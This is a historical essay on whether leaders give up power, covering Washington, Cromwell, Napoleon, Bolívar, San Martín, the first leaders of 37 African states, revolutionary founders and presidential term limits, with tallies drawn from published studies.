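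The custom lasted for more than 140 years, but few presidents were in a position to break it. Only 12 of the 44 who served up to 2017 completed two full consecutive terms, according to the Congressional Research Service. After Jackson left in 1837, Ulysses Grant was the next to do so, and he wanted a third term. In 1876, party leaders explored the idea with his tacit approval but dropped it after a public outcry. In 1880, about three years after leaving office, he sought the Republican nomination. He led on most of the convention's ballots and came within about 65 votes of winning, according to figures in Kallenbach (1952), *Constitutional Limitations on Reëligibility of National and State Chief Executives*. The delegates eventually chose James Garfield.

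Theodore Roosevelt had served most of his assassinated predecessor's term when he won his own in 1904. On election night, he promised that he would "under no circumstances" accept another nomination. He kept the promise in 1908, but grew dissatisfied with his chosen successor and ran in 1912, explaining that he had only ruled out a third consecutive term. When the Republicans rejected him, he ran for a new party, split the Republican vote and lost. Woodrow Wilson may have hoped for a third term in 1920, even after a severe stroke.

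Grant's and Theodore Roosevelt's bids for a third term were legal, so they do not count as evasion attempts, but they are evidence about self-restraint. The two-term custom held against both men because delegates and voters enforced it. Grant's record in office also counted against him, so the custom does not explain all of the resistance he met.

Franklin Roosevelt broke the two-term custom in 1940. He had not committed himself to running when Germany overran much of western Europe that spring. In July, he had a senator tell the Democratic convention that delegates were free to vote for anyone, which they correctly understood to mean that he would accept. He won that election and another in 1944, and died in April 1945. His choice was defensible by Washington's reasoning in the letter to Lafayette, because there was a great emergency and voters trusted the man in office. But it also shows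 that a custom gives little protection once a popular leader can point to a crisis.

Republicans won control of Congress in 1946, and the following year Congress proposed the Twenty-second Amendment, which prohibits anyone from being elected president more than twice. The states finished ratifying it in 1951. Supporters of Richard Nixon, Ronald Reagan and Barack Obama later campaigned for repeal during those presidents' second terms. Reagan favoured repeal too, though only for future presidents. In a 2013 poll, 81% of respondents opposed repeal.

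### Character and reputation

The usual claim that Washington twice gave up power when others urged him to keep it slightly overstates the evidence for his character. Nobody is known to have offered him rule over the whole country in 1783, and Armstrong's letter was partly an attack on his caution. In 1792, serious and well-placed advisers pressed him to stay in office, and he did.

Washington's conduct over the whole period is better evidence. Over more than twenty years, he used emergency powers cautiously, rebuked Nicola, calmed the officers at Newburgh, resigned, retired and then refused to come back. The temptations varied, and he resisted them both when he was losing the war and after he had won it. Cromwell and Napoleon also commanded victorious revolutionary armies, and both took power. It seems very likely that he did not want to rule by force.

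The main counterargument is that Washington was rewarded for leaving with a better reputation. The comparison with Cincinnatus made him famous. McDonald recounts in *Cincinnatus Reborn* that the painter Benjamin West later claimed King George III had called Washington "the greatest character of the age". Hillman observes in *Resignation of Military Commission* that this admiration soon brought him out of retirement. He presided over the Constitutional Convention in 1787 and became president two years later, so giving up a shrinking army had gained him a better office than he could have seized.

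Washington cannot have planned this in 1783, because the presidency did not exist. But he knew that his countrymen feared standing armies and would honour a general who disbanded one. At Newburgh he had offered his officers the same incentive, warning them not to tarnish their glory and describing how posterity would praise them.

Wanting to be admired for giving up power is a useful trait in a ruler because it gives him a reason to leave. Other generals could have had the same admiration and preferred to rule. But wanting the respect of his fellow citizens gives him a reason for restraint only where they would object, whereas a dislike of dominating others should restrain him towards anyone in his power.

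### Washington as a slaveholder

Washington also had near-absolute power over the people he enslaved. His power at Mount Vernon, his Virginia estate, had no set end, and the people he enslaved there could not vote him out or take him to court for mistreating them. Head says that Washington mostly controlled his furious temper in public but often vented it on servants, aides and enslaved people.

Washington lived in Philadelphia while he was president, and Pennsylvania law let enslaved adults claim their freedom once an owner living in the state had kept them there for six months. He had the people he enslaved taken out of the state before the six months were up, which restarted the count. In April 1791 he told his secretary, Tobias Lear, to find a pretext that would deceive both them and the public. Washington had let his own six-month powers lapse in 1777, but he evaded this limit on his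 power over other people.

In May 1796, while Washington was preparing the Farewell Address, a young enslaved woman named Ona Judge escaped from his household to New Hampshire. He had the Treasury secretary ask a customs official there to send her back. She offered to return if the Washingtons would promise that she would be free when they died. Washington refused to bargain with her, and she never went back.

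Washington's will freed the 123 people he owned outright, but only after his wife's death. He could not legally free the roughly 150 others, including Judge, who belonged to the estate of his wife's first husband. But Virginia had allowed owners to free their slaves since 1782, and Robert Carter, another rich planter there, began freeing more than 450 people in 1791. Washington could have freed his own slaves at any time in his last seventeen years, but he kept his power over them until he died.

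Washington's wish for a good reputation explains this record better than a general dislike of domination, since most of the men whose respect he wanted did not expect him to free anyone. He may also have sincerely believed in self-government while thinking it did not apply to the people he owned. Either way, his restraint towards Congress would have poorly predicted how he treated Ona Judge.

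## Cromwell, Napoleon and the liberators of Spanish America

Several other generals, like Washington, commanded a victorious army after an old government had fallen. Oliver Cromwell and Napoleon Bonaparte kept power. In Spanish America, which broke away from Spain between about 1810 and 1825, José de San Martín gave up power and left, Agustín de Iturbide became an emperor, and Simón Bolívar offered to resign for more than a decade before he did. José Gaspar Rodríguez de Francia, a lawyer rather than a general, took over the new state of Paraguay in the same years and ruled it until he died.

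### Cromwell and the crown

Parliament's army defeated King Charles I in the English civil wars. In December 1648 soldiers shut out the members of Parliament who opposed putting him on trial, and the remaining members, known as the Rump, had him beheaded the next month. By 1653 Cromwell commanded the army and had beaten the royalists in England, Scotland and Ireland. On 20 April, while the Rump was debating a bill for new elections, he brought in musketeers and turned the members out. Historians disagree about whether the bill would have let the members keep their seats, because Cromwell took it away and no copy survives.

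Cromwell could have called an election himself, but he and his officers picked an assembly of 140 men and gave it supreme authority in July, though he kept command of the army. The assembly quarrelled over religion and the law, and in December its moderate members handed their authority back to him. Four days later he became Lord Protector for life, under a constitution that one of his generals, John Lambert, had drafted.

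In 1657 another Parliament, from which his council had excluded about a hundred elected members, offered Cromwell the crown, and he refused it. Sherwood's *Oliver Cromwell, Kingship and the Humble Petition and Advice* dates the offer to 31 March and the refusal to 8 May. The Cromwell Association's *Speech to the House of Commons in the Banqueting-House at Whitehall* notes that Cromwell argued from his conscience, for which he answered to God and not to Parliament. But on 25 May he accepted the same constitution with "Lord Protector" in place of "King". He began creating hereditary peers and took the traditional coronation oath at his second investiture.

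Cromwell refused the title of king but kept his power, as Augustus did when he refused the dictatorship. The refusal was also convenient, given opposition in the army. Lambert and other officers opposed a monarchy, but Sherwood quotes the Venetian envoy's opinion that the ordinary soldiers objected only to the word "king".

Some of the people who wanted Cromwell to be king hoped the title would restrain him. They argued that the law had already defined a king's powers, so everyone could tell when a king exceeded them, while nobody knew the limits of a Protector's powers. Cromwell discusses this argument in *His Highness's answer at the Conference at the Committee*, available on British History Online, and replies that Parliament could attach the same limits to any title it liked. He dissolved that Parliament too, in February 1658, and died in office that September.

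### Napoleon from consul to emperor

France in 1799 had two elected councils and a five-man executive, the Directory, which had annulled elections it disliked and relied on the army to survive. One of the directors, Emmanuel Sieyès, wanted a new constitution and needed a general to impose it. Napoleon had just come back from Egypt. On 10 November the deputies of the lower council shouted him down, and soldiers cleared the hall. Sieyès had expected to direct the new government, but Napoleon outmanoeuvred him within weeks and became First Consul with a ten-year term.

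He then had at least two good opportunities to give up power or accept a limit on it. In 1800 the exiled heir to the throne asked him to restore the monarchy, and Napoleon replied that the prince would have to walk over a hundred thousand corpses. In March 1802 he made peace with Britain, ending ten years of war, and the Senate then offered him a second ten-year term. He instead held a plebiscite on whether he should be consul for life, and the official count was about 3.6 million in favour and fewer than 10,000 against. By then he had got rid of his main critics in the legislature, and his government was restoring slavery in colonies where the Revolution had abolished it.

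In 1804 the police uncovered a royalist plot to kill Napoleon. His supporters argued that the state would be safer if he had an heir, since an assassin would then gain nothing, and in May he became hereditary emperor. The plot also gave him a reason to banish General Jean Moreau, his most serious military rival. He abdicated in April 1814, after enemy armies had taken Paris and his own marshals had refused to go on fighting. Within a year he returned from exile and took power again, but he lost it for good after Waterloo in June 1815.

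### Peru, Mexico and Paraguay

San Martín led an army over the Andes from Argentina to free Chile, and entered Lima in July 1821. He made himself Protector of Peru and promised to step down once a congress could meet. By July 1822, his admiral had quarrelled with him and taken the fleet away, Buenos Aires no longer supported him, and a Spanish army still held the highlands. That month he met Bolívar at Guayaquil to ask for help. They talked alone, so nobody knows exactly what they said, but Bolívar had the stronger army and seems to have been unwilling to share the command. While San Martín was away, his opponents in Lima forced out his most powerful minister.

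San Martín opened Peru's first Congress on 20 September, resigned the same day and left the country. Congress asked him to keep commanding the army, but he refused. In his farewell proclamation, he warned that a successful soldier is a danger to a new state, however unselfish he may be. He could perhaps have kept power for a while, but he might have had to fight Bolívar as well as Spain, so his departure was only partly voluntary. His conduct in 1829 is better evidence that he was willing to give up power. After he sailed back to South America, the general who had just seized Buenos Aires offered him the government there. He refused to take sides in a civil war and returned to Europe.

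In Mexico, Iturbide had fought the rebels for years as a royalist officer before he changed sides in 1821 and won over most of both armies. His plan for independence reserved the throne for a Spanish prince, but Spain rejected it. A congress opened in February 1822, and Iturbide, who headed the regency, could have let it choose the government. Its members included republicans who distrusted him, and they discussed cutting the army and separating his political office from his command. On the night of 18 May his soldiers proclaimed him emperor. Congress agreed the next day, surrounded by troops and a shouting crowd.

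Agustín de Iturbide, the emperor of Mexico, dissolved Congress in October 1822. But he had no money to pay his troops, and in February 1823 the general he had sent to crush a revolt at Veracruz joined it. Iturbide recalled Congress and abdicated on 19 March, ten months after taking the throne. He returned from exile the following year, and a firing squad shot him.

Paraguay became independent in 1811 with little fighting. From October 1813 Francia and an officer, Fulgencio Yegros, took turns governing. In 1814 a congress made Francia sole ruler for a limited term, and in 1816 another made him dictator for life. He never called another congress. He kept a small army under officers he chose himself, and Buenos Aires, which claimed Paraguay, was a permanent outside threat. He had Yegros executed in 1821 after discovering a conspiracy, and ruled until he died in September 1840.

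### How Bolívar became a dictator

Bolívar said more than the others about the danger of men like himself. In 1819, with much of Venezuela still under Spanish control, he told a congress at Angostura that nothing was so dangerous as leaving one citizen in power for long, because the people get used to obeying him and he gets used to commanding them. He gave his authority back to the congress, which promptly elected him president. Two years later he became president of Colombia, which then included Venezuela and Panama and would soon include Ecuador. He told its congress that a man like him was a dangerous citizen in a popular government.

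Bolívar's first long dictatorship was in Peru. After San Martín left, Peru's politicians and generals fell out, the war went badly, and in February 1824 Congress gave Bolívar unlimited powers. In *Mensaje que el Libertador Simón Bolívar debía presentar al Congreso Nacional*, a message for Peru's Congress dated February 1826, he recalls that he received the command when the country was in the worst of calamities, and that victory at Ayacucho restored the republic.

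By Bolívar's own account, the emergency in Peru ended with the battle of Ayacucho in December 1824, but he was still dictator more than a year later. He offered to resign in 1825, and Congress asked him to stay. In 1826 he wrote a constitution for Bolivia with a president for life who chose his own successor, which he thought would spare the country the disorder of elections. Peru adopted it at his request, but Lima rejected it in January 1827, after he had returned to Colombia.

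Bolívar had gone home because Colombia was breaking up. General José Antonio Páez had rebelled in Venezuela, while the vice-president, Francisco de Paula Santander, defended the constitution of 1821. In February 1827 Bolívar sent the Senate his resignation. He wrote that republicans looked at him with secret fear because they had learned from history that all men like him had been ambitious. In what amounts to a base-rate argument against himself, he added that Washington's example could not clear him, since a few exceptions proved little against a whole history of oppression by the powerful. He also admitted that he did not feel innocent of ambition. Congress refused the resignation, and he stayed.

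In April 1828 a convention met at Ocaña to revise the constitution. Bolívar wanted a stronger executive, but Santander's side had more votes. In June Bolívar's supporters walked out, which left the convention without a quorum. A meeting in Bogotá then asked Bolívar to take full power, and in August he made himself dictator by decree. He promised to call a congress for January 1830, and told Colombians to pity both the people who obey and the man who commands alone. In September conspirators broke into the palace to kill him, and he escaped through a window. His government executed fourteen people for the plot, but he commuted Santander's death sentence to exile.

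A decent person could have found a reason for each of these steps. The convention had failed, civil war seemed likely, and nobody else had as much authority with the army. But the convention had failed because his own supporters left it, so his side had helped create the emergency. His republican convictions may even have made the decision easier, because someone who sincerely regards his dictatorship as a temporary sacrifice has less reason to feel guilty than someone who knows he wants to rule.

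Bolívar kept his promise about the congress. It met in January 1830, he resigned, and he was out of office by May. By then he was seriously ill and Venezuela was leaving the union. *The last Bolívar* (Acevedo Tarazona and Villamizar, 2015) traces his views on staying or retiring through his letters of 1829 and 1830, and describes the breakup of Colombia in those years as inevitable. If that is right, he had little power left to keep. But when his supporters seized Bogotá in September 1830 and asked him to return, he refused to accept the presidency from a rebellion. This is probably the best evidence that his scruples were real, though he was also dying by then, and died in December.

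### Character, old institutions and indispensability

| Ruler | Outcome | Chance of keeping power at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Cromwell | Death in office, 1658 | Very good |
| Napoleon | Tries to stay and succeeds, 1802 | Very good |
| San Martín | Leaves on time, 1822 | Doubtful |
| Iturbide | Removal, 1823 | Poor |
| Francia | Tries to stay and succeeds, 1816 | Very good |
| Bolívar in Peru | Removal, 1827 | Poor, since he was abroad |
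| Bolívar in Colombia | Leaves on time, 1830 | Poor |

Napoleon and Francia both started with a fixed term and replaced it with rule for life, so Napoleon's later defeat and Francia's death don't change their classification. The classification of Bolívar's second entry is generous, because he set the date himself after suspending the constitution.

Nobody in the table clearly gave up power when he had a good chance of keeping it. But these men were chosen because they are famous, and a general who hands over power quickly is easy to forget. George Monck, for example, marched his army to London in early 1660, as England's government was collapsing, and might have tried to rule. Instead, he brought back the members of Parliament whom soldiers had shut out in 1648, let a newly elected Parliament recall the king, and accepted a dukedom.

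Character must explain part of the difference between these men. San Martín turned down power twice, seven years apart, and Napoleon took it back at the first opportunity. But their political opinions were a bad guide to what they would do. San Martín wanted a king for Peru and sent agents to Europe to find one. Bolívar was a republican who had warned against men like himself, so anyone choosing a ruler in 1821 by reading speeches would probably have chosen him.

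Institutions older than each revolution may have mattered more. Washington had to deal with thirteen state governments whose assemblies long predated the war. The French revolutionaries had abolished the old courts and provincial assemblies, and had gone through three constitutions before Napoleon's. In Spanish America the crown had kept most high offices for men from Spain, and Bolívar complained in 1815 that this had left Spanish Americans with no practice in governing themselves.

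Cromwell is the difficult case for this explanation. The English Parliament was centuries old, and he dismissed it with a few dozen soldiers. Its age did little to protect it once the army had expelled most of its members and the rest had become unpopular. The old institutions did make his rule easier to undo, because Monck had a Parliament to hand power to and most people knew how it was supposed to work. San Martín had no such institutions in Peru, and he left anyway. Five months later the army mutinied and chose the next president. So a general can give up power even where institutions are weak, but his departure is then more dangerous for everyone else.

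That danger is the basis of the argument from indispensability, which is that the new state will collapse without its leader, so he has a duty to stay until it is safe. Cromwell compared himself to a constable keeping the peace of a parish, and Sherwood quotes Parliament telling him that he was "more able to govern us in peace and prosperity than any other whatsoever". Napoleon's supporters used the argument to make him emperor. Bolívar seems to have believed it for years. San Martín had less reason to believe it because Bolívar was available to finish the war, which may have made it much easier for San Martín to leave.

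The leaders may have used the argument to excuse what they already wanted to do, as Napoleon probably did, but it was sometimes true. Peru nearly lost its war after San Martín left, and Cromwell's son Richard lasted less than nine months as Protector. But a ruler who stays can make himself indispensable. Cromwell had dismissed one Parliament after another, so Richard inherited an army that did not respect him and had no settled civilian government to counter it. Bolívar's dictatorship drove Santander, the most experienced administrator in Colombia, into exile.

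Francia went furthest, ruling for 24 years without a congress and naming no successor. When he died, several small groups of officers and soldiers overthrew one another for about six months. Then a congress met, appointed two consuls and continued to govern an independent Paraguay.

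## Founders of states and revolutionary regimes in the twentieth century

Counting every ruler who meets a criterion unrelated to how they behaved is fairer than picking famous men like Cromwell and Napoleon. One convenient group is the first leaders of the 37 African countries that became independent between 1956 and 1968. Historians know how each of them left power.

### The first leaders of 37 African states

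The closest published count, in Powell and Chacha's *Closing the Book on Africa's first generation coups* (2019), covers a slightly different group, the first leaders of 39 countries south of the Sahara that left European rule after the Second World War. Of the 38 who lost power before Robert Mugabe of Zimbabwe did in 2017, soldiers removed half and eight died naturally. The group includes countries that became independent after 1968, such as Angola and Zimbabwe, and leaves out North Africa.

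The tally below of the 37 is therefore the author's own. The first leader is whoever held most of the executive power at independence or within a few months of it, whether as president, prime minister or king. His exit is the event that ended his first period in power, ignoring interruptions of less than a year. The tally leaves out Zanzibar because it merged with Tanganyika to form Tanzania within five months of becoming independent.

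| How the leader left | Number | Leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Military coup | 18 | Ben Bella (Algeria), Maga (Benin), Yaméogo (Burkina Faso), Mwambutsa IV (Burundi), Dacko (Central African Republic), Tombalbaye (Chad), Lumumba (DR Congo), Macías Nguema (Equatorial Guinea), Jawara (Gambia), Nkrumah (Ghana), Jonathan (Lesotho), Keita (Mali), Ould Daddah (Mauritania), Diori (Niger), Balewa (Nigeria), Kayibanda (Rwanda), Olympio (Togo), Obote (Uganda) |
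| Death in office | 8 | Khama (Botswana), Houphouët-Boigny (Côte d'Ivoire), M'ba (Gabon), Touré (Guinea), Kenyatta (Kenya), Mohammed V (Morocco), Margai (Sierra Leone), Sobhuza II (Swaziland) |
| Defeat in an election or a parliamentary vote | 5 | Banda (Malawi), Ramgoolam (Mauritius), Osman (Somalia), al-Azhari (Sudan), Kaunda (Zambia) |
| Other forced exit | 3 | Youlou (Congo-Brazzaville), Tsiranana (Madagascar), Bourguiba (Tunisia) |
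| Retirement | 3 | Ahidjo (Cameroon), Senghor (Senegal), Nyerere (Tanzania) |

Only three of the 37, or 8%, retired. Some of the other cases are hard to classify, but this doesn't affect the bottom row. The king of Burundi fled during a coup attempt, and his son formally deposed him the next year. In Congo-Brazzaville, the army asked Fulbert Youlou to resign after refusing to protect him from protesters.

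The eight leaders who died in office are a mixed group. Seretse Khama had won contested elections in Botswana, and voters could have replaced him. Sékou Touré ruled Guinea through fear for 26 years. Milton Margai died only three years after Sierra Leone's independence, so we can infer little about whether he would have left.

The coups also make the 8% retirement rate hard to interpret. Soldiers killed Sylvanus Olympio less than three years after Togo became independent, and he might otherwise have retired later. Nine of the 37 lasted at least twenty years, and three of those nine retired. Of the other six, two died in office, two lost elections, and two were removed by a coup or a subordinate. A third is much higher than 8%, but none of the 37 retired for good before spending two decades in power.

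Fear may explain some of the founders' reluctance to step down. According to Powell and Chacha, every founder whom soldiers removed before Mugabe ended up dead, in prison or in exile, and a quarter of them died during the coup or soon after. A president who retired gave up his guards and his control over the prosecutors, so he had to trust his successor.

### Exits by decade

Posner and Young (2007), in *The Institutionalization of Political Power in Africa*, recorded how 227 leaders in 46 sub-Saharan countries left office, from independence to the end of 2005. Nearly three-quarters of those who left in the 1960s and 1970s did so through a coup, another violent overthrow or assassination. The share was just under 70% in the 1980s, less than half in the 1990s, and 19% between 2000 and 2005. African leaders had once been two to three times as likely as leaders elsewhere to leave violently,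 but by then the difference had disappeared.

The remaining 81% were peaceful exits, which include natural deaths and electoral defeats, so not all of these rulers gave up power willingly. Voluntary resignation had become the most common exit, with 17 cases between 2000 and 2005, but term limits triggered nine of them.

African presidential elections also became more competitive. In the 1960s, the incumbent faced an opponent in only two of 26 elections, while in the 1990s more than 90% had more than one candidate. Between 1960 and 1990, the only African president to lose an election was Aden Abdullah Osman of Somalia, in 1967. The rules and the pressure from citizens and foreign governments to follow them clearly changed around 1990. It seems unlikely that African politicians also became much more modest.

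Two other counts suggest that retirement was rare. Hughes and May (1988), in *The Politics of Succession in Black Africa*, found about 53 irregular changes of leader and 21 peaceful ones between 1965 and 1987. Only four of the peaceful ones followed a retirement, about 5% of all the changes. NewsDay's *How African presidents leave power*, a preliminary analysis of 333 exits across the continent up to November 2025, lists 20 voluntary resignations, or 6%, and counts separately the 48 leaders who left at the end of a constitutional term. Both percentages are fairly close to the 8% for the founders, but the three groups overlap, so they are not independent confirmation.

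The same analysis lists 112 coups, more than any other kind of exit. Coups have recently become more common again, so the improvement that Posner and Young measured was real but reversible. The Standard's *Africa coups* counts ten coups in five years.

### Nkrumah and the presidency for life

Kwame Nkrumah won three elections under British rule before he led Ghana to independence in 1957. The following year, his government gave itself the power to jail people for up to five years without trial. A referendum in 1964 made Ghana a one-party state and Nkrumah, in effect, president for life. Posner and Young point out that losing the referendum would have been unthinkable. In February 1966 the army and police overthrew him while he was travelling in Asia, and he died in exile in 1972.

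Nkrumah had tried to protect himself against the army. Levitsky and Way (2022), in *A Theory of Revolutionary Durability*, report that he tried to introduce political commissars and party cells, which would have let his party watch the officers. The army, which the British had built, strongly resisted, and the dispute contributed to the coup.

Azumah's *It lies with politicians to stop coups not soldiers but how* quotes Akwasi Afrifa, one of the coup's leaders, who later argued that the armed forces automatically became the opposition because Ghanaians had no constitutional way to oppose the government. The excuse was convenient for Afrifa, but it contains some truth. Nkrumah had closed every peaceful way of replacing the president, so anyone who wanted a new one would need soldiers.

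### Senghor, Ahidjo and Nyerere

Léopold Sédar Senghor became Senegal's first president in 1960. In 1962 he won a struggle with his prime minister, Mamadou Dia, who then spent about twelve years in prison. Senghor's party had no legal rival for much of the next decade, but in the mid-1970s he allowed a few opposition parties. He had the constitution changed so that the prime minister would inherit the presidency. Senghor resigned at the end of 1980, with more than two years of his term left, and Abdou Diouf, who had been prime minister for ten years, succeeded him.

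Senghor is probably the clearest case among the 37 of a ruler giving up power voluntarily. He was 74 and the economy was doing badly, but nothing obvious forced him out. He had won the last election easily, and no general was threatening him. Diouf inherited the office without an election, which his critics resented. Their party stayed in power until 2000, when Diouf lost an election and conceded.

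Ahmadou Ahidjo governed Cameroon for 22 years and imprisoned many of his opponents. In 1979 he changed the constitution so that his prime minister, Paul Biya, would succeed him, and in November 1982 he resigned, citing poor health. However, he kept the chairmanship of the only legal party and seems to have expected to direct Biya from there. The two men soon fought over whether the party or the president had the final say. Ahidjo went into exile in 1983, and a court sentenced him to death in his absence for plotting a coup, although Biya commuted the sentence. In April 1984 Ahidjo's supporters in the presidential guard rebelled, and troops loyal to Biya crushed them.

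Ahidjo gave up the presidency voluntarily, but apparently not power. Biya, the successor he had chosen, drove him out within a year, which shows why other rulers might hesitate to retire. Biya kept the office far longer than Ahidjo had. *Africa's Leaders for Life* lists him among three African heads of state who had each ruled for more than three decades by early 2019.

Julius Nyerere became prime minister of Tanganyika at independence in December 1961 and resigned six weeks later to rebuild his party. He returned as president in 1962. From 1965 Tanzania had one legal party, and voters could only accept or reject him as president. In the 1970s his government moved millions of rural people into planned villages, many of them by force. The relocations did a lot of harm, and the people affected had no way to vote him out.

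Nyerere retired as president in 1985. Edward Sokoine, whom he had been preparing for the job, had died in a car crash the year before, so the party chose Ali Hassan Mwinyi instead. Nyerere remained chairman of the party until 1990, but he did not try to recover the presidency and came to favour allowing other parties. He could probably have stayed president for years. He and Senghor show that a ruler can run a one-party state without intending to rule for life. Such a ruler can still do great damage before he leaves, as Nyerere did with his village programme.

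Hughes and May suggest that age, illness, weariness and the wish for a safe retirement can persuade even a jealous ruler to name an heir. Siaka Stevens of Sierra Leone, who was not a founder but whose retirement was the fourth in their count, chose the head of the army as his successor partly because he thought a soldier could best protect him. Most of these reasons concern the ruler's health or fears, and he need not dislike power to act on them.

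### Mugabe and Mandela

Zimbabwe became independent in 1980, too late to be included in the group of 37. Robert Mugabe, who had led one of the two main guerrilla movements, won the election that followed the peace settlement. During the 1980s his troops killed thousands of civilians in Matabeleland, where his main rival had most of his support. In 2008 Mugabe came second in the first round of a presidential election. His supporters then attacked the opposition so violently that its candidate withdrew from the second round, and Mugabe stayed in power.

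The army kept Robert Mugabe in power for 37 years and then removed him over who would succeed him. In November 2017 he dismissed his vice-president, Emmerson Mnangagwa, whom the generals supported, and appeared to be clearing the way for his wife. Soldiers took control on 14 November and obtained his resignation a week later, when he was 93. Powell and Chacha note that he was the first founder in their group to lose power in a coup without being killed, imprisoned or exiled. They suggest that modern coup leaders treat the leaders they oust well because they want other governments to accept them.

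Nelson Mandela became president of South Africa in May 1994, at 75, after 27 years in prison. The constitution allowed him two terms. He said early on that he would serve only one, handed the leadership of his party, the African National Congress, to Thabo Mbeki in 1997, and left office in June 1999. The party won about two-thirds of the vote that month, so he could almost certainly have had a second term.

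Mandela clearly left voluntarily, but he had much less power to give up than Nyerere or Ahidjo. In 1995 the new Constitutional Court struck down his proclamations on local elections, and he publicly accepted the ruling. A second term would have ended when he was nearly 86. He also can't simply be counted with the three retirements among the 37, because South Africa is outside that group. Mandela is famous partly because he left, so adding him would bring back the selection effect that a fixed group is supposed to avoid.

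### Founders of revolutionary regimes

The men who led the century's best-known revolutions mostly stayed in power until their health failed. Vladimir Lenin took power in Russia in 1917, had a series of strokes starting in 1922, and died in January 1924. Mao Zedong ruled China from 1949 until he died in 1976. Fidel Castro ruled Cuba from 1959 until 2006, when he needed emergency surgery and handed his duties to his brother Raúl. Fidel formally gave up the presidency in 2008 and the party leadership in 2011. Kemal Atatürk was president of Turkey from the founding of the republic in 1923 until he died in 1938.

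In 1959, as his Great Leap Forward was causing a famine that killed tens of millions of people, Mao passed the post of head of state to Liu Shaoqi. He remained chairman of the party, so anyone counting only resignations from office would wrongly include him among the rulers who gave up power. When he thought Liu and others were taking the country in the wrong direction, he started the Cultural Revolution against them, and Liu died in detention.

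Castro's exit looks more like a retirement, but he handed power to his brother because he was seriously ill. Lenin was already too ill to govern when he tried to influence the succession. In notes he dictated in the winter of 1922–23, he advised his colleagues to remove Stalin as general secretary, but they kept him.

Levitsky and Way explain why revolutionary regimes are so hard to remove. Of 355 autocracies since 1900, they count 20 as revolutionary, meaning that a mass movement from outside the state overthrew the old order by force and then tried to transform society. They exclude Turkey because Atatürk and his allies were already officials and army officers. About 71% of the revolutionary regimes lasted thirty years or more, compared with 19% of the other autocracies. In any given year, the revolutionary regimes were about a fifth as likely to collapse as the others.

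Their explanation starts with how radical these governments were. Most new rulers of a weak state look for allies, but revolutionaries seized property, attacked religion or tried to export the revolution, which made powerful enemies at home and abroad. Seventeen of the 20 regimes faced a civil or foreign war. Some, such as the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia, lost and disappeared. Those that survived emerged with leaders united by a shared enemy, few rival organisations left, and an army the revolutionaries had built themselves. The same people often belonged to both the party and the army, so officers had little reason to overthrow the party. Stalin purged 90% of his top commanders in 1937 and 1938, and the army did not move against him.

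With only 20 cases, a few different judgments about what counts as a revolution could change the percentages noticeably. War may also have eliminated the weakest regimes instead of strengthening the others, though Levitsky and Way include the early failures in their count. More importantly here, Levitsky and Way measure how long a regime lasts, and a regime can outlive many rulers. Mexico's lasted from 1915 to 2000, and from 1934 each of its presidents left after six years.

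Even so, their theory describes what happens when a ruler removes most of the external checks on his power. Mao kept control of his army even while encouraging fighting that brought China close to civil war, whereas Nkrumah's army overthrew him. Levitsky and Way also argue that many revolutionary leaders were unusually ideological, and took risks that make no sense for someone who only wants to stay in power. Anyone screening these men for personal greed might have passed several of them. They believed they were building a better world, which gave them a reason to stay in power and to continue their policies after millions had died.

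### Heirs and ruling parties

Every founder who stepped down voluntarily left his own party in control. The parties of Senghor, Ahidjo and Nyerere had no serious rivals, Mandela's had a large majority, and opposition parties were illegal in Castro's Cuba. The founders who handed power to opponents, such as Kenneth Kaunda in 1991, had tried to stay in office and lost.

This weakens the retirements as evidence of restraint. A president whose colleagues will continue his policies and protect him from prosecution gives up much less than one whose enemies will take power. But he still loses something, because a successor who commands the army can ignore him, as Ahidjo discovered. Similarly, in Mexico, Plutarco Elías Calles chose and managed several presidents after his term ended in 1928, until one of them, Lázaro Cárdenas, deported him to the United States in 1936.

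A strong party may also have made the retirements possible. Touré never chose an heir, and his suspicion of plots discouraged anyone from becoming one. When he died in 1984, his party split over who should succeed him, and the army took over within days. A founder who destroys every possible successor can truthfully say that his country would be in danger if he left, as Francia could have in Paraguay.

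Atatürk's party eventually went further in giving up power than any of the founders did. In 1950, 26 years after the republic was founded and 11 years after Atatürk died, his successor, İsmet İnönü, allowed a competitive election, lost it and left office.

### Taking power and leaving it

The way a founder took power might predict how he will leave it, but the evidence is incomplete. The Africa Center for Strategic Studies counted 14 African leaders who had evaded term limits, and found that ten of them had come to power through a coup, a civil conflict or military support. Yoweri Museveni of Uganda, who won a guerrilla war in 1986, fits this pattern. Testing the link would also require the same figure for leaders who respected their limits, some of whom had started as coup leaders too, such as Jerry Rawlings of Ghana.

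Most of the 37 founders took over through negotiation and elections, and almost none of them retired, so taking power peacefully did not ensure that a founder would give it up. Winning a war did not make a founder's own position safe either. Ahmed Ben Bella came to power in Algeria after a long war of independence, and his defence minister, Houari Boumédiène, overthrew him in 1965. The regime survived, as Levitsky and Way would predict, but its first president spent about fourteen years in detention. In 1980 the army of Guinea-Bissau overthrew Luís Cabral, whose movement had also fought for independence.

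How a founder came to power therefore seems to be a better guide to who will be able to remove him than to whether he will want to leave. A founder who inherits a colonial army has to worry about its officers, while one who arrives with his own fighters has to worry mainly about his comrades. Mandela and Mugabe both led movements that took up arms against white minority rule, spent years in prison, and took office after a negotiated settlement and an election. Yet Mandela chose to step down after one term, while Mugabe stayed for 37 years until he was forced out.

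## Presidents who reached their term limits

Most founders of new states had no set date for leaving office, but a president with a term limit has one, and it is usually easy to work out. Researchers can therefore list every president who reached a limit and record whether each one left. Many of these presidents had far less power than Francia or Mao, but there are hundreds of them, and they weren't chosen for being famous.

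*On the Evasion of Executive Term Limits* (Ginsburg, Melton and Elkins, 2011) covers 428 constitutions since 1789 that gave the head of state a fixed term. Over 60% of them also limited the number of terms. The usual maximum is now two, as in the United States under the Twenty-second Amendment, though some Latin American countries allow only one.

### Counting the attempts

*The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (2020) contains the most detailed modern count. It covers countries whose constitutions limited presidents' terms at any point after 2000, except for a few very small or unusually complicated ones. In these 106 countries, a president's last permitted term was due to end on 234 occasions up to August 2018. For each country, Versteeg, Horley and colleagues read news reports and scholarship and wrote a memo on whether the president had tried to stay, by what method,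 and with what result.

A president who got past one term limit and later reached another appears on the list twice. Álvaro Uribe of Colombia is listed for 2006, when he obtained a second term, and for 2010, when he failed to obtain a third. China's legislature abolished the limit on Xi Jinping's office in March 2018, but he is not listed because his second term ran until 2023 and he could still have left on time.

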